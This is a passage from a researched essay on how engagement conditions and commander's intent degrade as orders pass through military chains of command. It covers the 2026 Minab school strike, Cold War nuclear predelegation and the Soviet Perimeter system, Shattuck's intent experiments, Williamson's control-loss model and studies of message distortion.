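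Records had listed a school in the southern Iranian town of Minab as a military site for years. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit the school and killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). The Pentagon has not released its report on the strike, and the United States has not publicly accepted responsibility. Most of what is known about the investigation comes from unnamed officials.

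Satellite images show that by 2017 walls and new entrances separated the school from the neighbouring base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. A 2018 image shows a football pitch and play markings on the ground. In 2019 an analyst recorded changes at the site, but in a tool that was not linked to the official targeting database. Analysts reviewed the building several more times, but no one updated the database, according to people quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026).

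In Uruzgan, people changed the facts as they passed them on. At Minab, according to officials, the database entry went forward unchanged but was out of date. Accurate copying could not fix that, so someone needed to compare the entry with the building as it then stood.

Officials involved in the investigation described several missed chances to do this. The order to hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours left little time. Some Central Command staff expected the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that uses AI to combine intelligence for commanders, to point out old or inconsistent information. The officials could not explain this expectation, and Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it. Hegseth had also dismantled most of the Pentagon's units for preventing civilian harm, which cut Central Command's team from ten people to one.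 Nobody from these units reviewed the site. Such a review had become routine but was not compulsory, and it is unclear whether it would have caught the mistake.

A UN fact-finding mission concluded in September 2026 that there were reasonable grounds to believe the attack was a war crime. According to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, the mission found that the school building was the intended point of impact, so the missiles had not strayed from the base next door. The US State Department rejected the findings. The mission's account of the intelligence differs somewhat from the officials'. It found that the United States acted on information that a senior Iranian commander was at the site without adequately verifying it, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. Both accounts could be true,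 since an outdated record would make such a tip easier to believe.

Palantir has since added a function to Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind a target for anything that should rule it out. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that the function had already caught some anomalies.

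## What happens to conditions for nuclear use that are delegated in advance?

A nuclear attack might begin by killing the president or cutting the president's communications with the forces, leaving nobody both entitled and able to order retaliation. An enemy who expected this would have more reason to strike first. Predelegation is one answer, but a commander acting on it has to judge alone whether the conditions for nuclear use hold, perhaps with no reports from outside.

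For much of the Cold War, a few dozen well-aimed warheads could have disabled the American command system, according to *Loose cannons* (Blair, 2020). Blair had been a missile launch officer and had supported Looking Glass, a command aircraft that the Air Force kept aloft around the clock with a general on board. Its three-mile trailing antenna tended to jam, and studies predicted that the electromagnetic pulse from nuclear explosions would leave the pilot unable to steer within minutes.

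### Eisenhower's conditions

President Eisenhower first authorised nuclear weapons for air defence, in April 1956. In May 1957 he approved a broader authorisation, and officials spent more than two years turning it into instructions for individual commanders. Burr (2001), a historian who published the instructions, says the recipients included the heads of European Command, Atlantic Command and Strategic Air Command, which controlled the long-range bombers and missiles.

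The main conditions for using nuclear weapons under advance delegation depended on where the attack fell. They appear in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC* and in a 1964 summary by McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, which the National Security Archive released.

| Part | Attack on US forces overseas | Nuclear attack on the United States |
| --- | --- | --- |
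| Trigger | A major assault on major US forces | A nuclear strike on US territory |
| Standard of evidence | No action on "accident or misinformation" | The same, and an attack confirmed by procedures that the president had approved |
| Release authority | The commander, if there was no time or means to get a presidential decision | The commander, if communication with the president was impossible |
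| Limits and exceptions | Only the attacking forces, not Soviet territory | Only the enemy identified as responsible |
| Expiry | Contact with the president or a successor | Contact with the president or a successor |

The condition for attacks overseas was broad enough, as Burr points out, to cover both nuclear and conventional attacks, so the commander in Europe could have answered an overwhelming tank offensive with nuclear weapons. Commanders had to "make every effort" to consult the president first, but only as far as they could while preserving their commands. They did not have to consult anyone before acting against incoming bombers or against submarines about to launch missiles.

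Eisenhower worried about how others would read these words. In June 1958 he objected to a draft because giving such authority to a local commander "would be getting pretty far out". He wanted only six or seven top commanders to see the instructions, and each had to certify that he had shown them to nobody else. In November 1959 he asked the deputy defence secretary, Thomas Gates, to meet the commanders and make sure they were of "one mind" about the letter and spirit of the text. This was close to a backbrief, which would have helped the Marines in Beirut.

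He also saw the risk of further delegation. In December 1958 he said he did not want commanders to pass the authority down, for example to the head of the Seventh Army in Europe, without his specific approval.

### Loss of contact as evidence of an attack

In most orders, losing contact matters only because the commander can no longer reach the person who could give permission. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* also treated lost contact as evidence that the triggering condition, an attack on the United States, had been met. The commander had to identify every possible means of communication beforehand and try them if contact failed. Once he had established that communication was impossible, he could assume that an attack had occurred. The government has withheld so much of the text that it is unclear what he could do next.

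Losing contact was weaker evidence of an attack if links often failed for other reasons. Ellsberg, in *The Doomsday Machine Summary*, recalls that Pacific commanders lost contact with Washington every day. If a link failed once a day and the chance of a Soviet attack in a given year were one in a hundred, about one outage in 36,500 would result from an attack. An attack would be much more likely in a crisis, and trying every other link would rule out most ordinary failures, but a commander who inferred an attack from one dead line would nearly always be wrong.

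The Minuteman missile force treated silence in a similar way. Five crews controlled each squadron of 50 missiles, and normally two crews had to "vote" to launch. But *Mad Fiction* (Blair, 2014) explains that one crew's vote would launch the whole squadron after a delay of at least 30 minutes unless another crew vetoed it. If the other four crews were dead, their silence counted as agreement. The crew still needed a valid launch order, so this rule gave it no authority to start a war.

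### What Ellsberg found in the Pacific

Daniel Ellsberg studied nuclear command around 1960 as an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the Air Force. The Navy had borrowed him to examine how Admiral Harry Felt's Pacific forces would react to an order to attack. He reported that the Pacific command had passed its authority down to subordinate commanders, for use if they in turn lost contact with Felt's headquarters in Hawaii. The reasoning was the same as Eisenhower's, since Felt could also die or lose his communications.

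The Press' *Minor officers 'had N-attack authority'* (1977) reported Ellsberg's most alarming example, his account of a major at the Kunsan air base in South Korea who had 12 aircraft, each with a 1.1-megaton bomb, and felt he could order them to attack targets in Russia and China.

Forty years later Ellsberg described a narrower belief. He told Davies (2017), in *'Nuclear War Planner' Reflects On The Cold War*, that the officer thought he could send the aircraft off if he believed they were in danger. They would circle at a rendezvous point and return unless they received a positive order to attack. Returning without an order is the safer default, and designers must also choose a default for an autonomous drone that loses its link.

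If the pilots had never taken off on a real alert before, they might instead have concluded from the silence that the base no longer existed. Ellsberg asked the commander what they would do. The commander thought most of them would come back, and added that if one went ahead, the others might as well go too, because the war would have started. By his own estimate, his permission to protect his aircraft could have led to an attack that nobody had ordered.

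*The Doomsday Machine* (2017), Berkeleyside's review of Ellsberg's book, simplifies the story. In the review, the major could have started a war because atmospheric interference cut his communications and he assumed an attack. In Ellsberg's fuller account, pilots would also have had to disobey the plan.

Documents confirm that Eisenhower delegated authority to senior commanders, and that he knew they might pass it on. Blair wrote that they did, sub-delegating to admirals and generals, usually of two-star rank, including the general aboard Looking Glass. A former superior of Blair's, later deputy head of Strategic Air Command under Reagan, told him after retiring that he himself could have ordered an all-out nuclear attack. This evidence is separate, but it is also testimony rather than documentation, and it does not show that the authority was passed to officers as junior as a major.

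Ellsberg is the only source for the Kunsan conversation. His brother buried the copies of his nuclear papers in a rubbish dump, which a tropical storm scattered in 1971. Ellsberg told Schechtman (2017), in *Daniel Ellsberg on Nuclear War*, that he had reconstructed the material from surviving notes, memory and memos he wrote for his lawyers. The officer may well have said what Ellsberg remembered, but his words would show what the officer believed about his authority, not what his orders allowed.

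It is also unclear whether the further delegation broke Eisenhower's rules. Ellsberg wrote that the theatre commanders delegated with Eisenhower's authorisation, and in 1977 he said he had seen a handwritten authorisation for the Pacific commander. Eisenhower's words of December 1958 suggest otherwise, though he could have given his specific approval later. A subordinate officer had little chance of checking, because Eisenhower had allowed only a handful of people to read the original. This secrecy was meant to limit the risk, but it also made errors further down the chain of command harder to find.

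Under Eisenhower's instructions, a commander's authority ended once he could reach the president again. The Atlantic commander also had to warn the crews of his retaliatory aircraft that he might recall them before they reached their targets. Ellsberg also found no procedure in the Pacific for stopping an attack after the order to execute it. A president who regained contact could have ended the commander's authority without being able to stop the bombers. Blair disagrees, writing that all the forces held codes for an order to end the war at a set time. He does not date those codes, so they may have come after Ellsberg's visit.

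### What General Power believed under Kennedy

Ellsberg reported his findings to Bundy, who was shocked. According to Blair, Kennedy's advisers saw the arrangement as "an unauthorized launch waiting to happen" and recommended ending it. But Kennedy worried about how the Defense Department would react if he overruled a revered general like Eisenhower. He did not revoke the old letters or sign new ones.

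Eisenhower's instructions ceased to apply once commanders made contact with the president, but they apparently had no provision for a change of president. When Kennedy did not address them, commanders had to decide whether his silence left them in force. According to Blair, General Thomas Power, who led Strategic Air Command during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, "believed without question" that he could transmit the launch order if communications with Kennedy failed.

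Power had some basis for this belief. The instructions named his post, the National Security Archive describes Kennedy as having tacitly reaffirmed them, and Johnson approved essentially the same text in March 1964. But the instructions required a confirmed nuclear attack on the United States as well as dead communication lines. Blair's sentence about Power mentions only the lines. This may be shorthand, since Blair's 2020 article gives both conditions, but if Power thought dead lines were enough, he had dropped the more important condition. Blair does not give the source for Power's belief.

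The public did not know about any of this. When Barry Goldwater raised the subject in the 1964 election campaign, Johnson denied that any such authority existed and never corrected the statement.

### What Moscow allowed in Cuba

Soviet leaders disliked predelegation, which Blair calls anathema in a centralised political culture. Their deployment to Cuba in 1962 tested that attitude. General Issa Pliyev commanded some 40,000 Soviet troops there, with missiles that could reach American cities and short-range nuclear weapons for use against an invasion.

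Ellsberg told Davies that Moscow had delegated the use of nuclear weapons to local commanders before Kennedy announced the blockade on 22 October. General Anatoly Gribkov, who helped plan the deployment, said thirty years later that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had given Pliyev spoken permission that summer to use the short-range rockets against an American landing if he could not contact Moscow. The General Staff drafted a written version in September, but the defence minister, Rodion Malinovsky, did not sign it. But on 22 October Moscow told Pliyev to repel any attack with all his forces except the nuclear ones. On 27 October it repeated that he could not use nuclear weapons without its approval.

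If Gribkov was right, Pliyev was first told orally that he could use nuclear weapons if he lost contact with Moscow during an invasion, and then received a written order forbidding it. The later order should have prevailed, but nobody knows what Pliyev would have done if he had been invaded and cut off.

Under a separate rule, Pliyev's air defence crews could fire their conventional anti-aircraft missiles if the Americans attacked, but not at planes that were only taking photographs. On the morning of 27 October, an American U-2 spy plane crossed Cuba. Pliyev's officers expected air strikes or an invasion at any moment, and Cuban gunners had begun firing at low-flying American aircraft on Fidel Castro's orders. The U-2 had probably photographed Soviet positions and would soon be out of range.

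Two of Pliyev's deputies, Generals Stepan Grechko and Leonid Garbuz, tried to reach him for permission and could not. Grechko then gave the order himself. A missile brought down the plane over eastern Cuba and killed the pilot, Major Rudolf Anderson.

Pliyev's deputies acted without his permission. Nobody had told them that they could decide in his absence, but they treated his absence as if it gave them that authority. They also read the condition for firing too broadly, because a reconnaissance flight was not an attack, even if it might help to prepare one. Soviet forces followed Moscow's rules about nuclear weapons that day, but the deputies broke a less closely guarded rule about ordinary missiles, which could have led to the same war. Kennedy's advisers had earlier agreed to bomb an anti-aircraft site if one shot down a U-2, but Kennedy chose to wait.

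Malinovsky mildly rebuked the officers, telling them only that they had been hasty. Khrushchev wrote to Castro the next day and blamed the Cubans for the shot.

A permission to use nuclear weapons came closer to failing at sea that same day. In Ellsberg's account to Davies, American crews were dropping practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. The submarine's captain and second-in-command thought they were under attack and decided to fire the torpedo. They also needed the consent of a more senior officer, Vasily Arkhipov, who refused. Crew members' recollections differ on how close the captain came to firing. Arkhipov's consent was required only because he happened to be aboard, so the other submarines had one fewer check.

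### Perimeter

In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a system for retaliating after the loss of its leaders. Its official name is Perimeter, and Western writers often call it the "Dead Hand". Blair describes it as apparatus that automated retaliation, while Ellsberg calls it a system of delegation. By the accounts of former Soviet officers and designers, both descriptions are partly right. It worked in roughly this order:

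1. In a crisis, the leadership or General Staff switched the system on, which gave a provisional permission to retaliate.
2. Sensors looked for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, such as shock waves, flashes and radiation.
3. The system checked whether its links to the General Staff still worked.
4. If it detected explosions and the links were dead, authority passed to a small crew of duty officers in a deep bunker.
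5. The crew launched command rockets, which would fly across the country and radio launch orders to the surviving nuclear missiles.

Perimeter used a predelegated condition with most of its checks built into equipment. Contact had to be lost, and sensors had to detect explosions. A broken cable alone would not have met the condition, nor would an earthquake while the General Staff was still in contact. Perimeter was therefore stricter than the surviving Atlantic text, which let a commander infer an attack from the loss of contact.

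It also gave a Soviet leader an alternative to firing on an uncertain warning. He could switch the system on and wait, knowing that retaliation would follow if the warning was true and he died.

The designers considered a version without the crew, but the Soviet Union is not known to have put one into service. It is hard to judge how much difference the officers would have made. They could have stopped the launch by refusing to approve it, but deep underground, with no word from the General Staff, they could have learned little beyond what the equipment showed them. The Peruvian general was in a similar position, because he could check each step only through the people asking him to approve it. A crew trained to carry out the procedure would also have had little reason to doubt it.

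The United States also had command rockets, on six Minuteman missiles in Missouri. According to Blair, crews recorded the launch order into these rockets only after receiving it, so the rockets relayed a decision that someone had just made. Perimeter's rockets would instead have acted on permission from leaders who might already be dead. A Russian commander said in 2011 that Perimeter was still in service.

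### The American arrangement now

A hearing of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee (2017) opened with the statement that only the president, and no general, admiral or defence secretary, can order the use of nuclear weapons. Blair reports that President Clinton and Defense Secretary William Perry rolled back predelegation in about 1993. He learned this from senior generals, and Perry confirmed it. But in 1998 the Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show* cited unnamed sources who said some elements of predelegation still existed. Ellsberg was convinced that delegation continued, though he admitted he had no direct knowledge. Blair's account is the best supported, because he names an official who would have known.

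A president could quietly reverse this change. *Authority to order the use of nuclear weapons*, a study of American law, concluded that the president may delegate this power to subordinate officers "virtually without limitation", and that any such delegation would be highly classified. According to Blair, Clinton and Perry left the codes for authenticating launch orders and unlocking weapons in military hands, so the military kept the physical means to order a launch after losing permission to do so. A launch crew cannot tell from a correctly coded order whether the president approved it.

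Without predelegation, more depends on the president deciding in time. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) gives analysts' estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes to absorb the information, review the options and choose. Blair estimates about six minutes.

Although delegation alarmed Ellsberg, he considered some of it "almost essential", since one bomb on Washington could otherwise paralyse the country's retaliation. Blair accepted that delegation makes such an attack less tempting and relieves some of the pressure to fire on a warning that may be false. But he objected that authority could pass to commanders quickly in the confusion of a war and produce a launch the president never intended. Secrecy further weakens the case for delegation because, as Ellsberg argued, delegation cannot deter an attack on the leadership if the enemy does not know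 about it.

The argument for predelegation is strongest when the conditions require both confirmed nuclear explosions and a thorough but failed attempt to reach any lawful successor to the president. It is much weaker for a conventional attack overseas, where the president would probably be alive and the commander's main problem would be lack of time. Blair preferred to remove the need for predelegation by building a command system that could survive for months and keep the president or a successor in contact with the forces. He estimated that this would raise annual spending on nuclear command and warning systems from $4 billion to perhaps $8 billion or more.

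Blair expected that, until such a system existed, the question of delegation would come up again during an attack if a president chose to wait before retaliating. The president would then have minutes to set conditions that took Eisenhower's officials more than two years to write.

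## How much of an order is lost at each level of command?

Inquiries show how particular orders went wrong, but not how often orders go wrong, because commissions aren't appointed to study orders that arrive intact. An experiment can measure that rate, and the closest thing to one took place in the US Army in the 1990s. Lawrence Shattuck, an army officer, tested whether company commanders would act as their battalion commanders wanted once the plan no longer fitted the situation. Shattuck and Woods (2000), in *Communication of Intent in Military Command and Control Systems*, compare the problem to air traffic control and nuclear power plants. In all three, a distant supervisor sends plans that cannot cover every local situation, and the people on the spot have to adapt them by working out what the supervisor wanted.

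### Sixteen company commanders and 32 surprises

Four battalions took part: two of tanks, one of mechanised infantry and a cavalry squadron. Each battalion commander received a brigade order to defend an area and be ready to counterattack. He and his staff had a week to turn it into a battalion order, including a statement of his intent. Four company commanders in each battalion then had a week to write their own orders and brief them back to their battalion commander. The battalion commanders knew what the study was about, while the company commanders thought they were practising writing orders.

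The researchers then wrote two situation reports for each battalion. In one, something stopped the companies from carrying out their task, though they could still achieve the battalion commander's larger aim. In the other, the companies had finished their task easily and had to decide what to do next. The intent statements contained enough information to guide the companies in both cases. Each battalion commander described what he expected his company commanders to do, and the company commanders said what they would do. The battalion commander then judged whether their answers matched his intent.

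Sixteen officers with two reports each made 32 episodes, and the battalion commanders accepted 17 of the answers, or 53 percent. Six of these should not count as matches. In three, the company commander had misread the available information and arrived at the expected action by luck. In the other three, his action differed substantially from the one his superior had described, but the superior accepted it because the reasoning seemed to be on the right track. Excluding these six leaves 11 matches out of 32, or 34 percent.

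The officers who succeeded began by working out where friendly and enemy forces were. They referred to the procedures and the intent statement in the battalion order, and they recognised that they had to coordinate with neighbouring units before acting. Those who failed generally did not mention the intent statement. Some would not act without more information, and others stuck to their assigned task even though events nearby had put the larger aim at risk. Time served together ranged from one week to 21 months and made no clear difference, though with 16 officers only a strong effect would have been visible.

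The backbrief did not prevent the mismatches either. All the company commanders had briefed their orders back before the test, but a backbrief covers the plan, and the situation reports described events the plan did not cover. To find such differences, a superior would have to ask what the subordinate will do if the plan fails.

Some intent statements may also have been poor guides. The 97 that the psychologist Gary Klein collected ranged from 21 to 484 words. One brigade commander at an army training centre wrote a long statement that mostly told each unit how to do its job. When a battalion commander asked him to clarify the task, he replied irritably, in a few words, that another unit could not get through unless this one succeeded. That reply was probably more useful than the written statement.

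The 34 percent figure is uncertain. A 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 20 to 52 percent even if the 32 episodes were independent, which they were not, since each officer supplied two and four officers shared each superior. The battalion commanders were also judging how well they had conveyed their own intent, which may have made them generous. A mismatch does not always mean that the order was unclear. One company commander decided to move his unit when there was no time to do so, and the enemy would have hit its flank on the way. He may have understood the aim perfectly but misjudged how much time he had.

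Most importantly, Shattuck tested intent, not engagement conditions. A company commander who guesses wrongly about the next objective can still know exactly when he may open fire. The result applies most directly to conditions that depend on judgement, such as hostile intent, where soldiers must also work out what a superior would want in cases the rules do not describe.

### Later tests of shared intent

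No direct replication seems to have followed, but other researchers have measured how well subordinates understand intent. In October 2006 American and Singaporean personnel staffed the headquarters of an imaginary peace enforcement force. In *Interpreting Commander's Intent*, Thomas, Pierce and colleagues (2007) gave them 24 statements to mark true or false. One of the false statements was that the commander would be happy for the force to get media credit for recapturing a naval base. The first group had email, text chat and face-to-face meetings, and the second also had video conferencing, shared maps and shared document-editing tools.

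The second group did much worse than the first, though the researchers had expected it to do better. Its average sensitivity, a measure of how well people tell true statements from false ones, was 0.49, against 1.35 for the first group. For someone with no bias towards answering "true" or "false", those scores correspond to about 60 and 75 percent correct, where guessing would give 50. The two groups were about equally confident in their answers, so confidence was a poor guide to who had understood the commander.

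The test did not isolate the effect of the software. Two-thirds of the first group had served in peace or stability operations before, compared with fewer than a fifth of the second. The first group's commander also gave one staff member the job of making sure everyone understood his intent, which may explain more of the gap than the software does.

Orvis, Ruark and Ratwani (2014), in *Scenario-based Training for Development of Leader-Subordinate Mental Models and Cohesion*, tried to improve subordinates' understanding of their leaders. They had 166 soldiers in 49 small teams discuss imaginary situations with a leader for 45 to 75 minutes, asking "what if" and explaining their answers. Afterwards, the subordinates' answers on a questionnaire were significantly closer to their leader's. The study had no control group, so some of the gain could have come from answering the questions a second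 time. Many teams were also made up of strangers grouped by the researchers that day, who had more to learn about each other than members of a real company would. Still, the method suits the problem in Shattuck's battalions, because it makes people compare how they would respond to surprises before they happen.

Winner, Freeman and colleagues (2007), in *A Metric for the Shared Interpretation of Commander's Intent*, replaced the yes-or-no judgement with a measure of how closely people agreed when they ranked possible courses of action. In a simulated law enforcement task, agreement improved when the leader's values were explicit.

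### If every handover keeps the same share

These experiments cover only one relay or a few, but economists have worked out what would happen over many. Gordon Tullock, who had spent nine years in the US Foreign Service, called the problem "whispering down the lane". Haeffele and Hobson, in *Inside Leviathan*, quote his claim that error grows exponentially with the number of people in the chain and with the complexity of the message. Downs (1964), in *A Theory of Bureaucracy*, argued that officials also interpret orders to suit themselves or their part of the organisation, and that these distortions often accumulate instead of cancelling out. With enough levels, he thought, much of what junior officials do might have nothing to do with the aims of those at the top.

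Oliver Williamson modeled this loss mathematically in 1967. *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015) explains and extends his model. Williamson defined control as the fraction of a superior's intentions that a subordinate effectively carries out. If every handover keeps the same fraction *p*, two handovers keep *p* × *p*, and *n* handovers keep *p*ⁿ.

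| Share kept at each handover | After 2 handovers | After 6 | After 9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 98% | 96% | 89% | 83% |
| 90% | 81% | 53% | 39% |
| 53% (Shattuck's first count) | 28% | 2% | 0.3% |
| 34% (Shattuck's stricter count) | 12% | 0.2% | Less than 0.01% |

If each handover preserves 90 percent of an order, only 53 percent remains after six. American rules of engagement can pass through as many as nine subordinate levels, which would leave 39 percent at the same rate. To preserve 90 percent of an order through six handovers, each one would have to preserve more than 98 percent.

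There is good reason not to treat Shattuck's 34 percent as the share of an ordinary order that survives each handover. At that rate, 12 percent would remain after two handovers and almost nothing after six, and no army could function like that. He measured what happened when the plan had failed and subordinates had to guess, and most orders do not depend on such guesses at every level.

Removing levels reduces the number of handovers at which part of an order can be lost, but it also leaves each manager with more subordinates and less time for each. Suppose 100 people work under one head. If each manager supervises ten people, an order needs two handovers to reach the bottom, and if each supervises five, it needs three. If each handover keeps 90 percent of the order, the shorter chain keeps 81 percent and the longer one 73 percent. But the longer chain would keep more than the shorter one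 if the extra time per subordinate raised the share kept at each of its handovers above about 93 percent.

The meaning of "53 percent of an order" is also unclear. Suppose again that an engagement condition has five parts, each with a 98 percent chance of getting through any one relay. The whole condition then has about a 90 percent chance of getting through that relay complete. After six relays, the chance that it is still complete is 55 percent, although on average 89 percent of the parts remain. Most of the damaged versions lack just one part. But if that part is an exception for boats picking up survivors, everyone the exception was meant to protect may be killed under an order that is still 80 percent complete.

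### Where the inquiries contradict the formula

The same cause often affects several relays, but the formula treats each loss as independent. In Peru, the drafters left visual signals out of the written procedure, and officers who arrived later learned from that text. In the Uruzgan case, several people at different points in the chain expected to find insurgents and interpreted the same video to fit that expectation.

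The result changes when losses at different handovers share a cause, such as vague wording. If half of all orders are clear and keep 99 percent at each handover, while the other half are vague and keep 81 percent, the average after one handover is 90 percent, as before. After six handovers, the clear orders keep 94 percent and the vague ones 28 percent. The overall average is then 61 percent, higher than the formula's 53 percent, but it would badly mislead anyone holding a vague order.

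The formula also assumes that nobody restores the lost part of an order. Superiors sometimes do, for better or worse. At My Lai, Calley corrected his soldiers' reading of "take care of", and in Peru an officer made a fighter pilot repeat the warning shots. In both cases, the superior found out what the subordinates were doing in time to correct it.

Downs thought that top officials needed duplicate channels and ways to bypass the levels in between, even though these look wasteful. If two separate chains each had a 53 percent chance of delivering a condition, the chance that at least one would deliver it would be 78 percent. The recipient would still have to know which version to believe if they conflicted, and the chains would have to be completely separate. The Peruvian general and his command post did not have separate chains, because both depended on one relay officer. *Reducing Control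 Loss in Organizations* simulates Williamson's model with 3 to 11 levels to explore similar remedies, including a second hierarchy and mentoring.

Economists disagree about how much repair can achieve. Marris and Mueller argued in 1980 that, with effective monitoring, an organisation could grow without limit and lose no efficiency. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reject this because it would require a copy more faithful than the original. That is a fair objection to Marris and Mueller's equation, but a monitor who has the original can still put back what an earlier copy left out. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn also ran a simulation that adds the passage of time, and concluded that every organisation eventually reaches a point where its leaders know too little about what is happening to diagnose the problem, let alone correct it.

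The formula also doesn't account for additions, such as Geraghty's order about magazines in Beirut or Medina's definition of the enemy at My Lai. The word "presence" in the Marines' mission would score 100 percent on any count of surviving words. Orders can come into dispute even without a long chain, as with the Caribbean strike of September 2025, where the dispute is mainly about what passed between Hegseth and Bradley.

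Different kinds of instruction probably need different values of *p*. *Transmission Control through Organizational Hierarchy* analysed 2,363 questionnaires from 215 departments and compared two ways managers control subordinates. Control by results passed through three levels with relatively little loss. Control of how people do the work showed almost no consistency between levels, apparently because it depended on local conditions.

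These were not combat units, but the distinction between results and behaviour also applies to lethal orders. "Destroy the boat" describes a result, while most of an engagement condition governs behaviour: what to check, whom to ask and when to hold fire. If the finding carries over, a commander should expect the objective to reach subordinates more accurately than the conditions attached to it.

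### What people leave out when they repeat a message

Psychologists have studied chains of retelling for a century. Frederic Bartlett, whose experiments Williamson used as evidence, had people pass stories and arguments from one person to the next. Names and numbers rarely survived more than a few retellings, and opinions sometimes turned into their opposites. Participants often believed they had left out only unimportant details. In one series, a drawing of an owl became a recognisable cat after 18 people each copied the previous person's version.

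*The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains* (2015) counted how many pieces of information about a risk survived as they passed from person to person. In a typical chain, the first person's account contained 30 pieces, of which 13 remained in the second person's account and 3 in the last person's. People along the chain added seven new pieces, two of which were among the five in the last account. The chance of losing a piece was roughly constant from one link to the next, which supports Williamson's assumption. It also did not differ significantly between the kinds of information compared.

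Some of this loss comes from shortening the order and some from repeating it. *Message Distortion in Information Cascades* (2019) offers a way to separate the two effects by having some participants shorten a text step by step, each working from the previous person's version, while others shorten the original directly to the same lengths. Staff could make the same comparison by writing some pocket cards from the full rules and others from the summary of the headquarters above. Researchers have also begun to run such chains with language models instead of people. In *Lost Before Translation* (2026), models pass a text through 100 steps.

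The experiment most relevant to standards of evidence is about economic forecasts. For *The Transmission of Reliable and Unreliable Information*, Graeber, Noy and Roth (2025) recruited more than 5,000 people online. Some listened to a one-minute forecast, for example that a price would rise, and recorded a voice message to pass it on. The researchers varied both the forecast and how reliable it sounded. Other people heard either the original or a retold version and said what they believed. Speakers had a reason to be faithful because they earned more if their message changed listeners' beliefs as the original would have.

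A single retelling removed about 34 percent of the information about the forecast and 91 percent of the information about its reliability. Listeners who heard retold messages could hardly tell a careful expert from someone guessing. Weak and strong forecasts both seemed moderately reliable to them.

About two-thirds of the messages left out how reliable the forecast was. The speakers could recall the reliability when the researchers asked, and they considered it as important as the forecast itself, but it had not come to mind while they were talking. Lack of space was not the reason, since fewer than 30 percent of even the longest tenth of messages mentioned it. When a note on the recording screen reminded speakers to cover both the forecast and its reliability, the difference in how often they mentioned each disappeared.

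This result qualifies the finding that all kinds of information disappear at the same rate. Graeber and colleagues' study is the better test of this point because it deliberately varied reliability and measured the effect on listeners, whereas the study behind that finding sorted risk information into categories. Graeber and colleagues also cite a RAND study of the 2002 American intelligence estimate on Iraqi weapons, which found that the summary dropped several of the estimate's qualifiers and that its conclusions became more definite as drafts moved up the chain.

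On the *Vincennes*, likewise, a report of a possible F-14 soon became a report of an F-14. But forgetfulness does not explain every change described in the inquiries, since the drone pilot over Uruzgan added the qualifier "possible" to a report of children. Results from untrained volunteers who described a forecast from memory also may not apply well to soldiers who use fixed message formats. Still, the success of the reminder suggests that requiring those formats to include each report's source and certainty would help.

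### How certain is "reasonable certainty"?

Officers can receive a standard of evidence word for word and still apply different thresholds. "Reasonable certainty" does not specify a probability. Suppose a general takes it to mean 95 percent and a lieutenant takes it to mean 75. The general would then accept up to one wrong target in 20 and the lieutenant up to one in four, and neither would have any reason to notice the disagreement. Shattuck found battalion and company commanders who disagreed about the meaning of "delay", even though it is a technical term in army doctrine, so officers are unlikely to interpret a phrase made of two everyday words more consistently.

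Phrases about certainty are also easy to confuse. In a large collection of British conversations, Graeber and colleagues found that expressions of how reliable a claim is were about 40 percent more alike than the claims themselves. People say "maybe" or "I'm quite sure" about almost anything, so listeners have little to help them remember which phrase went with which claim.

Replacing the phrase with a percentage would make the author's meaning clear, but people might still not pass it on. Information about a forecast's reliability was lost faster than the forecast itself, even when the original messages gave both as numbers. A soldier also cannot measure whether a stranger is 95 percent likely to be an enemy. A requirement that two lookouts have seen weapons is easier to pass on and to check because it is a yes-or-no question. Meeting it doesn't prove that the stranger is an enemy, though,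 since both lookouts could make the same mistake and many civilians carry weapons.

### Intermediaries with their own aims

Williamson thought that control would decline even if everyone in the chain wanted the same thing, and would decline further if they did not. Game theorists have studied chains whose members want different things. *Hierarchical cheap talk* (Ambrus, Azevedo and Kamada, 2013) models a message that can reach the person who decides only through a chain of intermediaries, each of whom may want to influence the decision. "Cheap talk" means that sending a message carries no direct penalty, even if it is false.

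When everyone follows a fixed rule for what to say in each situation, the result depends on how biased the intermediaries are but not on their order. The intermediaries also cannot improve on what the sender could have communicated directly. Neither conclusion holds in general if some of them choose between messages at random, so in some cases an intermediary can help information get through. In the formula, by contrast, every additional handover does the same damage whoever makes it.

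*Hierarchical Bayesian Persuasion* (2022) models a junior official whose information must pass through each of her superiors to reach the president. Each superior decides how much of it to pass on. Since the official knows her superiors' preferences, she reveals only what all of them will pass on. A president can therefore learn more by choosing the right vice president.

The reports from Peru fit these models better than a model of random error. Random errors would sometimes have made a shootdown look worse than it was, but the officers' reports almost always erred in favour of a programme they had reason to protect. An on-screen reminder might help an officer who had not thought to mention the missing signals, but it would do little if the officer preferred to leave them out. To learn about signals omitted on purpose, Washington needed someone outside the programme to watch the tapes.

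## Does tighter central control keep conditions intact?

Some commanders and lawyers would reserve the authority to permit fire for senior commanders, because an order can lose a condition at every level it passes through. Others would delegate that authority and trust subordinates to understand what their commander wants. Some military lawyers think both camps worry too much about rules and permissions and too little about how soldiers are trained.

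The American-led air campaign against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria, which began in 2014, moved from central control towards delegation. At first, only the head of US Central Command could accept the risk of a strike that might kill civilians. The coalition later gave that decision to its task force commander or his deputy, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Changing the Rules of Engagement*. Many strikes also went through a strike cell, an operations room that coordinates video, intelligence and aircraft.

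Brigadier General Rick Uribe, who approved strikes in many parts of Iraq, explained the procedure to the Los Angeles Times (2017). Either a coalition official in the field had to see the target directly, or the cell had to confirm it with at least two kinds of intelligence from different sources. After a coalition commander approved the strike, Iraqi officials could refuse it, and the controller directing the aircraft could still call it off if a stranger walked into view.

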